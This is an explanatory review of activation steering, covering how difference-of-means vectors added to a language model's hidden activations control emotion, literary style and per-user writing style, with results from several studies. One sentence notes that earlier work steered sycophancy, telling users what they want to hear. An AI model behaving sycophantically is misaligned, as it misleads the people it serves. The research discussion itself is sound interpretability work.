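# Controlling a language model's style and persona by adding vectors to its hidden activations

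## How adding a vector to hidden activations changes what a model writes

Activation steering changes a language model's output by altering its hidden activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word. It doesn't change the model's weights, which are set in training. In the most common form, a researcher runs example texts through the model, finds a vector (a list of numbers) that separates the examples with some quality from those without it, and adds a multiple of that vector to the activations as the model writes. The quality may be a style, meaning the manner of a text as distinct from its content, or a persona, meaning a stable character or set of traits that the model expresses across answers. Part of the appeal is that a style can be stored in a few thousand numbers and switched off by skipping the addition.

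### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed vocabulary. For example, "cat" might become 1777 (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). A lookup table turns that number into a vector, an ordered list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, usually 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*).

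In each layer, the attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feedforward part then transforms each token's vector separately. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the sentence opening "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". At the bottom of the stack of layers, the vector for "it" holds little more than the fact that the word is a pronoun. Higher up, it also holds information about both "chicken" and "road", because "it" could refer to either.

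A hidden activation is the list of numbers a model holds for one token at one layer. Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta used in many steering experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers.

Each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result back, so the vector is a running total that each layer adds to. This running total is the residual stream, a way of viewing the model that Jurafsky and Martin credit to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks a token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

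A model's layers work by adding vectors to a shared total, and an experimenter can add one more. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that the remaining layers process the modified total and produce the probabilities for the next token from it. The added vector also affects later tokens indirectly, because they draw on the shifted activations of earlier tokens through attention and because every word the model picks becomes part of the text it continues.

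### The two formulas

Write h for the hidden activation at one chosen layer. The first formula produces the vector:

v = mean(h with the style) − mean(h without it)

The second applies it:

h' = h + αv

The two sets of texts used in the first formula are called the contrast, and subtracting one set's average activation from the other's gives the difference of means. The result, v, is a steering vector, a direction in activation space that the experimenter adds during generation to change the output. The number α (λ in some papers) is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the output away from the style, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. In most work on style and persona, experimenters add the vector at each token the model generates. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (October 2026) uses both formulas in nearly this form, so the basic method is still in use.

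The formulas leave several choices open. The first formula needs one h per text, but each token has its own, so the researcher must decide how to get a single h. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the activation at the last token, whereas *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) averages over the whole text. Researchers usually pick the layer by trying candidates on held-out examples, and often pick α the same way. They can also get v by other methods, such as training a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart and using its weights as the direction, which *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) compares with the difference of means.

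A toy model with three numbers per activation shows the arithmetic. The first number grows with formality, the second represents something all the texts share, such as being in English, and the third grows as a text has more to do with food. Two formal texts, the second of which is about food, have activations (2,1,0) and (4,1,2). Two neutral texts on the same topics have activations (1,1,0) and (1,1,2).

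- The formal texts average (3,1,1).
- The neutral texts average (1,1,1).
- The difference is v = (2,0,0).

The subtraction cancels the shared language and topic, leaving only formality in the vector (2,0,0). If the model's activation while writing new text is h = (0,3,1), adding this vector with α = 0.5 gives (0,3,1) + 0.5 × (2,0,0) = (1,3,1).

Suppose the added vector raises the first of three numbers in the last layer's activation from 0 to 1 and leaves the second at 3. Suppose also that the model scores each word by multiplying the activation by that word's list of numbers, position by position, and adding the results. A formal word with the list (1,0,0) then goes from a score of 0 to 1, while a word with the list (0,1,0) stays at 3. Because the model converts scores to probabilities exponentially, the extra point multiplies the formal word's odds relative to the other word by about 2.7.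 At a middle layer, the effect is less direct because later layers transform the changed activation before the model scores any words.

If the second neutral text instead has nothing to do with food, both neutral texts are (1,1,0), and so is their average. Then v becomes (2,0,1), and the same h turns into (1,3,1.5). Adding v now makes the output more formal but also pushes it slightly towards food, because the formal examples had more food in them than the neutral ones did. This is content leakage, in which a style vector carries the subject matter of its examples into the output. The same can happen with length, or with any other property that differs on average between the two sets.

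The usual protection is to build the contrast from pairs of texts with the same content. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* pairs a text in the target style with a paraphrase in the opposite style, such as a plain version of a figurative text. Zhang and colleagues pair a user's own writing with a model's generic answer to the same request. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) writes the first formula as an average of differences within pairs, but as Braun points out, this equals the difference of the two averages. Pairing therefore doesn't change the arithmetic, but it does keep the topics balanced. This matters more in a real model than in the toy example, because no single position among the 4,096 reliably represents topic, so nobody can tell by looking at v whether topic has affected it.

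### The assumption behind the method

Adding one fixed vector in every context makes sense only if a style corresponds to roughly the same direction wherever it occurs. The linear representation hypothesis is the general form of this idea. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the hypothesis's current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. They give that paper's claim as "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." A feature here is any concept or relation that researchers try to measure in the activations or change by intervening on them.

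The idea is older than today's models. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". Adding a male-to-female vector to "king" should therefore give a vector close to "queen". Steering applies the same reasoning to the activations of whole passages instead of single words.

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which is evidence against the strong version, while the weak version is so loose that hardly any result could refute it. Steering depends on a narrower claim than either, that a particular style has a usable direction at a particular layer of a particular model. This is close to what the survey calls the intervention version, that adding a steering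 vector can modify the concept, so a steering experiment tests the hypothesis for one feature. Many papers instead cite the hypothesis as a reason to expect their method to work. Lee and colleagues doubt that such support carries over between layers or definitions of a feature, and they seem right, because a direction for positive sentiment in one model is poor evidence that another model has one for sarcasm.

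Braun names two further properties that steering relies on. First, distance along the direction encodes the strength of the feature, so adjusting α controls how strong the feature is. Second, different features have perpendicular directions, so moving along one doesn't change the others. In practice, directions often overlap. In word vectors, for example, "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "nurse", so changing the gender also changes the profession. Balancing the example texts does not remove this overlap, because it is in the model.

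### Where the method came from

In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) searched for vectors that would make a language model write specific sentences. They used a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and kept its weights frozen. For each target sentence, they started with a random vector and adjusted it step by step to make the model write the sentence when given only that vector and a start marker. Vectors added in the middle of the model's 12 layers reproduced the sentences nearly perfectly, scoring above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word-for-word overlap. Vectors added at the very bottom scored 34, and those added at the very top scored about 7. The researchers suspected that the bottom holds only low-level information about words, and that too little of the model remains above the top for a vector added there to have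 much effect.

Recovering a sentence shows that the right vector can push a model to a particular output, but it doesn't show that a style has a direction. The second experiment came closer to showing that. It averaged the vectors of 100 positive sentences from Yelp reviews, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and added a multiple of the difference to the vector of a new sentence. At a strength of 1.5, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". Subtracting the same multiple turned a sentence about excellent taste into a loop of the words "bitter" and "taste". This work from 2022 therefore already had both formulas, along with the characteristic failure, repetition. Most of the computation went into finding the sentence vectors, each of which needed its own round of optimisation.

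Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed steering vectors without optimisation. Their method, activation addition, runs two short prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" through the model, subtracts one set of activations from the other, multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds the result to the activations near the start of the user's prompt. In their best-known example, the steered model continues "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The researchers picked the most striking of three attempts for each such example, so these show what is possible more than what is typical, but they also ran larger tests on toxicity and sentiment. A vector from one pair of prompts also includes any unintended differences between them.

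Averaging over many pairs reduces that noise, and this was the main change that Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) made in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (published in 2024 and often cited under the first author's earlier surname, Rimsky). Each of their pairs contained the same multiple-choice question twice, with a different final answer letter, one for the behaviour of interest and the other for its opposite. They averaged the differences in activations over hundreds of pairs and added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. They steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal, but no writing styles. Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) applied the same subtraction to style in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, using labelled texts instead of question pairs.

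The steering strength α is not comparable across papers. Turner and colleagues usually searched values between 3 and 20, while Panickssery and colleagues mostly used 1 and −1. α multiplies the vector v, whose length depends on the model, the layer and the contrast, so a larger α does not necessarily change the activations more.

### Prompting, retrieval and adapters

There are three common alternatives, and the simplest is prompting, which means telling the model how to write, as in "answer in a cheerful manner". Turner and colleagues acknowledge that prompting takes fewer resources and is more flexible than their own method. But it gives less precise control over degree, because, as Konen and colleagues point out, a prompt has to rely on vague grades such as "negative" and "extremely negative", while a steering strength can take any value. The two methods can also be combined, as Panickssery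 and colleagues did when they tested vectors on top of written instructions.

Retrieval adds samples of the user's past writing to the prompt for the model to imitate. A search program picks the samples that best match the current request. Zhang and colleagues object that the program matches by subject, so the samples may reveal more about what the user discusses than about how the user writes. They were proposing a competing method, but the objection is plausible. The problem they describe is another form of content leakage. Retrieval also lengthens the prompt for every request.

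The third option is to train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter for each user, a small set of trained weights added to a frozen model. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight table holds nearly 17 million numbers. An adapter changes it through two thin tables, which together hold about 65,000 numbers at a width of 8. The adapter needs such a pair for every table it modifies in every layer it covers, while a steering vector at one layer of the same model has only 4,096 numbers. However, Turner and colleagues call fine-tuning (further training of a model's weights) better understood and more flexible than steering, and doubt that steering could teach a model a new skill.

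Unlike prompting and retrieval, steering requires the ability to read and change a model's activations while it runs. Turner and colleagues noted that commercial model APIs generally did not allow this. Outsiders can steer a model whose weights are available to download, but they can steer a closed model only if the company running it offers steering as a feature.

### How researchers measure the result

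When researchers have text that a user really wrote, they can hide it from the model, have the model write its own version and measure the overlap. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps. If the user wrote "the soup was stone cold" and the model writes "the soup was very cold", four of the five words match in order and the score is 0.8. METEOR also compares words, but it accepts matching stems and synonyms and lowers the score when the matches are scattered. Both metrics are quick to compute and repeatable, but they measure style only indirectly, because "my soup arrived freezing" might be exactly how this user talks even though it shares only one word with the user's text.

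There may be no reference text for a trait such as cheerfulness. Researchers then use trait expression, a score for how strongly an output shows the intended style or trait. The score sometimes comes from a trained classifier and often from an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs. Panickssery and colleagues, for instance, had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10 for how much of the target behaviour they showed. An LLM judge can score thousands of answers, but its ratings depend on its instructions and may differ from those of human readers.

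A separate coherence score measures whether an output is readable, sensible and free of repetition. This score is necessary because a larger α tends to both strengthen the trait and damage the text, and the damage can leave the trait score high. For example, an answer that only repeated the word "wonderful" would count as very positive. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers reduced text quality, as judged by both GPT-4 and human readers, so they kept to a smaller range.

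## Emotions and literary styles learned from labelled texts

Konen and colleagues, a team at the German Aerospace Center, wanted a way to compute a style vector for any category of text that people had already labelled, such as angry comments or Shakespearean sentences. They tested their method on Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model built on Meta's LLaMA-7B. They scored the output with automatic classifiers, which left open whether human readers would notice the difference. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the first study, had 190 people rate the output of a newer model steered towards six emotions in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026).

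### Trained and averaged vectors

The labelled texts in the first study came from three collections:

- Yelp: 542,000 restaurant reviews, labelled positive or negative.
- GoEmotions: comments from the internet forum Reddit. The team used about 5,000 that clearly expressed sadness, joy, fear, anger, surprise or disgust.
- Shakespeare: 18,395 sentences, each with a modern translation.

Konen and colleagues compared two ways of turning such texts into vectors. The first trains a separate vector z to reproduce each sentence, as Subramani and colleagues had done, with up to 400 rounds of adjustment per sentence. The vector for a style s is then

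v_s = mean(z for sentences in s) − mean(z for sentences in all other styles)

The second way needs no optimisation. It runs each sentence through the model once and records the activation a:

v_s = mean(a for sentences in s) − mean(a for sentences in all other styles)

Both formulas subtract the average of every other style in the collection, so the user doesn't need to know what style the model would otherwise have written in. This also means six emotions need only six vectors, whereas a separate vector for each change from one emotion to another would require 30.

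Training vectors took much longer than recording activations. On a single high-end graphics processor, training took about 150 hours each for Yelp and Shakespeare and about 100 for GoEmotions, even though the team trained at only three layers and left out texts longer than 50 characters. After discarding the vectors that reproduced their sentences badly, the team had 470 per layer for Yelp, 491 for Shakespeare and 89 for GoEmotions. That is roughly six minutes of computing for each Yelp vector they kept. Recording activations took at most 8 hours per collection and covered every text.

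To see where the model represents style, the team trained simple classifiers to sort the Yelp reviews using the activations from one layer at a time. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive review above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC was at least 0.97 from the third layer onwards and almost perfect at layers 18 to 20. Steering had also worked best at those three layers in a small preliminary test, and the team used them for everything that followed.

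The preliminary test is probably the better reason for that choice, because a classifier can detect a style at layers where adding a vector does little good. In *Causal-Steer*, Wang, Yao and Chen (2026) tried steering many blocks of layers in Qwen2.5-7B, a newer open model. Steering worked best at about layers 18 to 23. In the first ten layers, it had much less effect and sometimes made the output worse.

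### What steering changed in Alpaca's answers

Konen and colleagues wrote 99 prompts. Fifty asked for a fact, such as "Who painted the Mona Lisa?", and 49 left room for opinion or feeling, such as "What do German bread rolls taste like?" The division is imperfect, since the subjective list includes a factual question about how caterpillars turn into butterflies.

On the subjective prompts, sentiment and emotion scores moved in the intended direction as the steering strength rose. Averaged vectors affected sentiment more strongly than trained ones, and steering towards positive sentiment worked better than steering towards negative. When asked how to respond to a rude customer, the model apologised and offered to help when steered towards joy, but wrote "I cannot allow you to speak to me in this manner" when steered towards anger. The Shakespeare vector turned a definition of happiness into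 a passage about the soul's release from "the bondage of sorrow". The evidence for literary style consists of examples like this one, without scores.

Adding the vectors barely changed the tone of factual answers. An answer such as a painter's name has no emotional tone for a classifier to detect, and it has few words for a vector to change. The researchers considered this an advantage, since a user who wants a plain fact still gets one. However, their scores measured only tone, not whether the facts stayed correct.

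For comparison, the team also tried prompting, by adding "Write the answer in a [...] manner" with the target style filled in. This hardly changed the average score for positive and negative sentiment, but it had a much larger effect for the six emotions. This was a weak test of prompting because it used only one short instruction and one early model.

High strengths broke the text. With a trained sadness vector at a strength of 1, a request to describe a fictional character produced an elderly woman "with a sadly sadly sadly" and so on. The point at which this happened varied with the prompt and the style. The Shakespeare vector still gave readable text at 1.6, while a headphone review collapsed into the word "great" at 1.9. (The researchers label the headphone example as steering towards negative sentiment, but the text grows more enthusiastic at each step, so the label is probably a mistake.)

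A vector could also change what happened in a story. Asked for an anecdote about a vacation, the model wrote about a relaxing beach trip with family when steered towards positive sentiment, and about racist abuse and a physical attack when steered towards negative sentiment.

### Training and averaging compared on equal data

The averaged vectors had an advantage in these tests because they drew on far more text, so the researchers also computed them from only the sentences for which they had trained vectors. For GoEmotions, that meant 89 sentences, about 15 per emotion.

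Neither method did well with so little data. From a strength of 0.75, the trained vectors produced mostly repeated keywords. The classifier scored this text highly, so the vectors seemed to steer every emotion except disgust and surprise. The averaged vectors were more stable but steered the subjective answers poorly, and those answers leaned towards joy whatever the target emotion. Braun compared vectors from small samples with a vector from 500 examples across 36 datasets, and found that most datasets needed about 150 examples, ten times the 15 used here, for the two vectors to point in nearly the same direction.

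Konen and colleagues concluded that averaging performed better and needed less computation. The evidence on computation is convincing, and the saving explains much of the better performance, because it makes it practical to use thousands of comments. Their evidence that averaging gets more out of each sentence is weaker. When they trained classifiers to recognise emotions from the 89 sentences alone, the trained vectors reached an AUC of 0.82 and the recorded activations 0.74, though they warned that this difference could be due to chance in such a small sample.

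Their verdict also applies to only one kind of training. A vector trained to reproduce a single sentence has to encode that sentence's words and topic as well as its style. More recent methods train one vector on a whole set of examples. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, describe such vectors as more effective than averaged ones, but note that researchers usually have to generate hundreds of steered answers per vector to find a good strength. They therefore train both the strength α and the vector v in h' = h + αv. To keep training stable, the larger the steps in α, the smaller the steps in v must be. According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), learned vectors in general are more complicated to train, have more settings to tune and give less interpretable results.

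*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (Popp, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on writing style. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote computer science abstracts in the style of each of 203 authors, working from three of the author's other abstracts. One set of vectors came from averaging activations and the other from a network trained to predict a vector from the three abstracts. An authorship classifier assigned 34.5% of the abstracts to the right author with averaged vectors and 35.0% with predicted ones, a difference of one abstract. Without steering, it still assigned 31.0% correctly, because it also recognises authors by their topics. It correctly assigned 53.2% of the authors' real abstracts.

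The averaged and predicted vectors were almost perpendicular, as two unrelated vectors with that many dimensions would be. Perhaps several directions can produce an author's style, in which case there is no single correct one to find. But both kinds of vector may just have moved the text away from the model's default and towards human-written abstracts in general. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run the control that would distinguish between these explanations.

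### Keeping the subject matter out

Content from the restaurant reviews leaked into the model's answers. Konen and colleagues report that the Yelp vectors often seemed biased towards food. When they used the positive Yelp vector at a strength of 1.2 and asked about a typical family's day in 1980, the model described a day "filled with great food, fun and memorable moments" and praised breakfast, lunch and dinner in turn.

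This is a little surprising, because both sides of the contrast were restaurant reviews and the subtraction should have removed what they shared. One possible reason is that happy customers write more about the food and unhappy ones more about the service, so mentions of food increase along with praise. The example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a family's day naturally includes meals. When Diallo and colleagues gave a different model nearly the same prompt without steering, its answer included bacon, toast, spaghetti and meatballs.

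The most direct remedy is to match the content of the two sets of texts more closely. Popp and colleagues compared each author's abstract with the model's own neutral abstract for the same paper. On a validation set of 203 abstracts, this gave a style accuracy of 36.0%, against 34.0% for contrasting one style with all the others. The gain suggests that closer matching helps, but it is far from decisive because it amounts to about four abstracts and was measured with a classifier that itself responds to topic.

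Wang and colleagues avoid the need for matched texts by running the same text through two versions of the model. For formality, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train one LoRA adapter on formal texts and another on informal ones. The training objective pulls together the activations of texts in the same style and pushes apart those of texts in different styles.
2. Run a formal text d through the model with the formal adapter and again without it, average the activations over the response, and subtract: Δv = f(model with adapter, d) − f(model alone, d).
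3. Do the same for the informal texts and reverse the sign of those differences.
4. Keep only the eight directions in which the differences vary most, using principal component analysis (PCA).
5. Take the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the differences. Unusual texts affect it less than they affect an average.

In the three-number toy model from the previous section, where the first number stands for formality and the third for food, a text might have the activation (1,1,2) without the adapter and (3,1,2) with it. The difference is (2,0,0), and the food cancels because the text is the same both times. But if the formal training texts were mostly about food, the adapter might also learn to write about food and produce (3,1,3). The difference would then be (2,0,1), so food would leak into it again. A result from the same paper suggests that adapters do learn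 more than style. When the researchers controlled style by blending the weights of two adapters, the answers shrank to about 100 tokens, like the adapters' training texts, while other methods produced about 500.

They tested the method mainly by controlling how technical an explanation is. On Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4.1 rated the difficulty of answers steered towards complexity at 8.42 out of 10 with the new method and 8.00 with ordinary averaged vectors. The gap was larger when three human annotators compared outputs from three methods on 50 questions. For complex answers, they chose the new method as best 65.3% of the time and averaged vectors 23.3%.

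It is less clear how much of this comes from removing content. Dropping the comparison between the model with and without the adapter lowered the difficulty score from 8.42 to 7.90. Using only the last token's activation, instead of averaging over the whole response, lowered it to 4.26. The researchers rated relevance and accuracy but did not count stray topics in the output. Their method also brings back the training step that averaging had avoided.

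Shrivastava, Nandu and Mundotiya (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization*, try to keep facts such as names and order numbers intact when steering changes the tone of customer-support messages. They replace these details with placeholders before steering and restore the real values afterwards. This recovered more of the details than steering alone, but the improvement was small (about 0.2 standard deviations), and they describe the overall recovery rate as modest.

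*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead splits the vector into components. The method computes many small difference vectors from pairs of similar tokens and uses them to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features. Steering with one feature at a time then shows what each contributes, which should let a researcher keep the tone without the food-related content.

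### Style axes without labels

All these methods need someone to name the style in advance and collect examples of it. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, instead look for styles in how a model's own answers vary. They have the model answer one prompt 30 times with high randomness, average the activations over each answer, and use PCA to find the two directions in which the 30 answers differ most. They then steer the model both ways along each direction, and a second language model names the difference in one word. Because every answer responds to the same prompt, the topic stays largely fixed, and nobody has to match texts by topic.

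For a message congratulating a team on a project launch, one axis ran from "Hey Team! Mission accomplished" to "Greetings esteemed colleagues", and the second model labelled it formality. To check whether people care about such axes, the researchers asked eight annotators which style controls they would want for each of 20 prompts. On Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the discovered axes matched something an annotator had asked for. When the researchers ran PCA on numerical representations of the finished texts, without the model's activations, only 38.4% of the axes matched, and they mostly captured differences in length and vocabulary.

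The matching was lenient: "snarkiness" could count as "sarcasm". In one run, requiring identical words reduced the share of matches from 62.5% to 25%. The method also did much worse on DeepSeek-7B-Chat, at 35.3%, because that model's answers differed mainly in format and structure. Mallavarapu and Gu found in early tests that vectors from labelled contrasts steered more strongly than those from their own method, so the method seems more useful for deciding which styles to offer than for producing them.

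### What human readers noticed

Diallo and colleagues kept the averaging method but changed most of the setup. They used Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored, a modified version of Meta's Llama 3 that had responded better to steering than the standard version in early tests. Their data was nearly 54,000 GoEmotions comments, including neutral ones, and they added the vectors at every layer instead of only three.

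The participants all spoke English as their first language and had passed a short test of recognising emotions in text. Each participant read the model's answers to one of 19 prompts, steered towards each of the six emotions at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. They rated every text from 0 to 7 for each emotion and for comprehensibility, giving more than 7,000 ratings. The table shows how strongly they perceived the target emotion with and without steering, two measures of effect size, and how closely their ratings matched an emotion classifier's.

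| Emotion | Rating at strength 0 | Rating at strength 0.35 | Effect of target emotion | Interaction of target and strength | Correlation with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.616 | 0.238 | 0.985 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.540 | 0.179 | 0.973 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.618 | 0.125 | 0.813 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.396 | 0.098 | 0.971 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.461 | 0.117 | 0.758 |
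| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.157 |

Steering increased every emotion except surprise, which fell slightly. Joy started high because the model's default tone was already cheerful, and it reached a peak of 4.63 at a steering strength of 0.30.

The effect sizes are partial eta squared values, which give the share of the variation in ratings associated with one factor after setting aside what the other factors explain. The value of 0.616 for disgust means that disgust ratings depended heavily on which emotion the researchers steered towards. It does not measure how much a higher strength helped. Strength alone had an effect of 0.291 for disgust and 0.113 for fear, but those figures average over all six vectors, five of which target a different emotion. The interaction between vector and strength is more informative because it shows how far the effect of strength on an emotion's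 rating depended on the choice of vector. The paper's abstract lists disgust and fear as the strongest effects, although the value for joy is slightly higher than either.

Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, above which the text starts to lose clarity. This is much lower than the values near 1 in the earlier study, mainly because the vectors now act at every layer and their effects add up. When Popp and colleagues added averaged vectors at all 36 layers of their model with a strength of 1, style accuracy fell to 2.5%.

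At a steering strength of 0.15, texts steered towards disgust were almost as comprehensible as unsteered ones (5.70 against 5.83), but their disgust rating was only 1.98 out of 7. At 0.25 the disgust rating rose to 4.54 and comprehensibility fell to 4.66, and at 0.35 comprehensibility was down to 2.77. Fear had a better trade-off, with a rating of 4.03 at 0.25 and comprehensibility still at 5.22. Texts steered towards joy and sadness lost only a little comprehensibility even at the highest strengths. The effects of a given strength therefore differ widely between emotions, and the researchers advise setting it separately for each one.

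The correlations with the classifier average 0.776 and range from 0.157 to 0.985. They compare emotion scores, although the abstract presents them as agreement about text quality. Each correlation is calculated from only eight pairs of averages, one for each strength, so two sets of averages that both rise will correlate strongly even if the scores for individual texts differ. The low value for surprise is to be expected, since neither set of averages changed much. The classifier looks adequate for checking whether a vector has some effect, but it is less reliable for identifying which emotion a text expresses. When the researchers steered towards anger, the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score passed 0.5.

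Readers also perceived a mixture of emotions. Steering towards anger raised their disgust ratings from 0.70 to 2.68, not far below the 3.10 they gave for anger, and steering towards disgust made texts seem angrier. Individual readers often disagreed, but averages over ten readers were fairly consistent for every emotion except surprise. The study didn't test prompting, so its ratings can't be used to compare steering with a plain instruction to sound angry.

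In Diallo and colleagues' own examples, steering changes the facts of a story, although they describe style as a filter that changes only the phrasing. Without steering, the model describes a 1980s family that eats well, watches television and plays board games. With the anger vector at 0.2, the children are "forced to wear the same clothes every day" and their mother can't afford a washing machine. The vector mostly added hardships that the family could be angry about, and the narration itself is hardly angry.

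## One vector per user, computed from past writing

Konen and colleagues could compute a vector for anger because their collection also held comments expressing joy, fear and sadness. One person's old headlines or product reviews don't come with contrasting texts like these. In StyleVector, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in 2025, a language model creates them by writing its own answer to every request the user once answered. The user's vector is the average difference in hidden activations between the user's texts and the model's.

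### Building the vector

The method needs a history of requests and the user's answers to them, such as news articles and the headlines the user wrote for them. It has four steps:

1. Give each past request to a general language model, which writes a neutral answer. The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo.
2. Run the request, followed by the user's real text, through the model to be steered, and record the activation at the last token at one layer. Do the same for the request followed by the neutral answer.
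3. Reduce all these pairs of activations to one vector v.
4. When the user makes a new request, add αv at the same layer to every token the model generates.

Both texts in a pair answer the same request, so the only content that should leak into the vector is material the user habitually adds without being asked.

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of doing step 3. The first is the usual difference of means. The second trains a logistic regression classifier to separate the user's activations from the neutral ones, then uses its weights, scaled to length 1. The third uses principal component analysis to find the vector v of length 1 that maximises the sum of (Δ·v)², where Δ is the difference within a pair. Squaring discards the sign, so one must still determine whether v or −v points toward the user's style.

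These methods can disagree. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, one that grows with the use of colons and one that grows with length. A user puts a colon in each of two headlines, but one headline is longer than its neutral version and the other is shorter, so the differences are (1,3) and (1,−3). Their mean is (1,0), which keeps the colons and cancels the length. The principal component is (0,1), because the headlines differ most from the neutral ones in length, even though this user has no consistent preference about it. Logistic regression would pick out the colons, since length doesn't help separate the user's headlines from the neutral ones.

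In the experiments, all three methods improved on the unsteered model. The difference of means performed very well despite being the simplest, and the researchers used it for their main results. Adding the vector at more token positions helped more, and layers from about the 15th of 32 onwards worked best. A negative α pushed scores below those of the unsteered model, and a very large α disrupted the text.

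### The headlines of user_310

One user in the news data, user_310, writes about children's safety. The user's real headline for a new article with tips for keeping teenagers safe online was "Social Media Gone Awry: Tips for Teens to Stay Safe". To see what the user's vector had captured, Zhang and colleagues looked for the tokens in the user's past headlines that were closest to it. The top five were ":", "ips" (the end of "Tips", which the model splits in two), "for", "What" and "Need". These fit past headlines such as "Leading Causes of Injury Death Among Children: What Parents Need to Know".

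Without the vector, the model wrote "Set boundaries and rules for internet use", which reads more like advice from the article than a headline. With the vector, it wrote "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents".

The researchers use this example to argue against retrieval. They ranked the user's old headlines by closeness to the style vector and, separately, by similarity of subject to the new article. The best match in style, a headline about hiring a nanny, came 16th by subject. The best match by subject, "Internet Predators: Parents, Monitor Your Children!", came eighth in style. The rankings differ, but the argument is weaker than it looks because retrieval placed two old texts in the prompt, and the second-best match by subject, "Parent Alert: Tips for Keeping Your Children Safe this Summer", has both the colon and the "Tips for". The headline written with retrieval,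 "Talking to Your Teen About Online Safety: It's Time to Get Real", also has a colon.

In a further test on the same user, changing the style of the old headlines changed the steered headline in the same way. When the researchers had GPT rewrite the old headlines in an exclamatory tone and computed a new vector from them, the steered headline ended in "A Must-Read for Parents!" When they instead had GPT remove the colons and subheadings, the result was "5 Tips to Keep Your Teen Safe Online".

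### Results on six writing tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested StyleVector on Llama-2-7B-chat with two public collections of personal writing, LaMP for short texts and LongLaMP for long ones. They left out the email tasks because the data is private. They compared StyleVector with retrieval, using two search programs, and with a LoRA adapter for each user, trained in two ways. The table gives scores on ROUGE-L, which measures words shared in the same order, and shows only the better of the two scores for retrieval and for LoRA.

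| Task | Average past texts per user | Unpersonalised | Retrieval | LoRA adapter | StyleVector | Gain over unpersonalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts | 120 | 0.2056 | 0.2035 | 0.2038 | 0.2060 | 0.0004 (0.2%) |
| Reddit posts | 50 | 0.1299 | 0.1256 | 0.1303 | 0.1361 | 0.0062 (5%) |
| Product reviews | 34 | 0.1380 | 0.1391 | 0.1364 | 0.1448 | 0.0068 (5%) |
| News headlines | 287 | 0.0398 | 0.0403 | 0.0407 | 0.0411 | 0.0013 (3%) |
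| Scholarly titles | 90 | 0.1086 | 0.0919 | 0.1100 | 0.1366 | 0.0280 (26%) |
| Tweets | 18 | 0.2506 | 0.2571 | 0.2341 | 0.2827 | 0.0321 (13%) |

StyleVector scored highest on every task, while every other method did worse than the unpersonalised model on at least one. It also had the highest METEOR score on all six tasks, excluding one adapter score that is evidently a misprint. Compared with no personalisation, it raised METEOR from 0.2950 to 0.2973 for abstracts and from 0.2588 to 0.3042 for tweets.

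The paper's abstract reports a relative improvement of 8%. In absolute terms, the average gain in ROUGE-L over the unpersonalised model is about 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, and four-fifths of that gain came from titles and tweets. The vector made practically no difference when the model wrote abstracts. The scores for news headlines are hard to interpret because they were about 0.04 with or without steering, which means the generated headlines shared almost no wording with the real ones.

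### Storage and speed

StyleVector's clearest advantage is storage. A user's vector takes about 0.01 MB, while a LoRA adapter takes 17 MB, which gives the paper's figure of a 1,700-fold reduction. For a million users, the vectors would take 10 GB and the adapters 17 TB.

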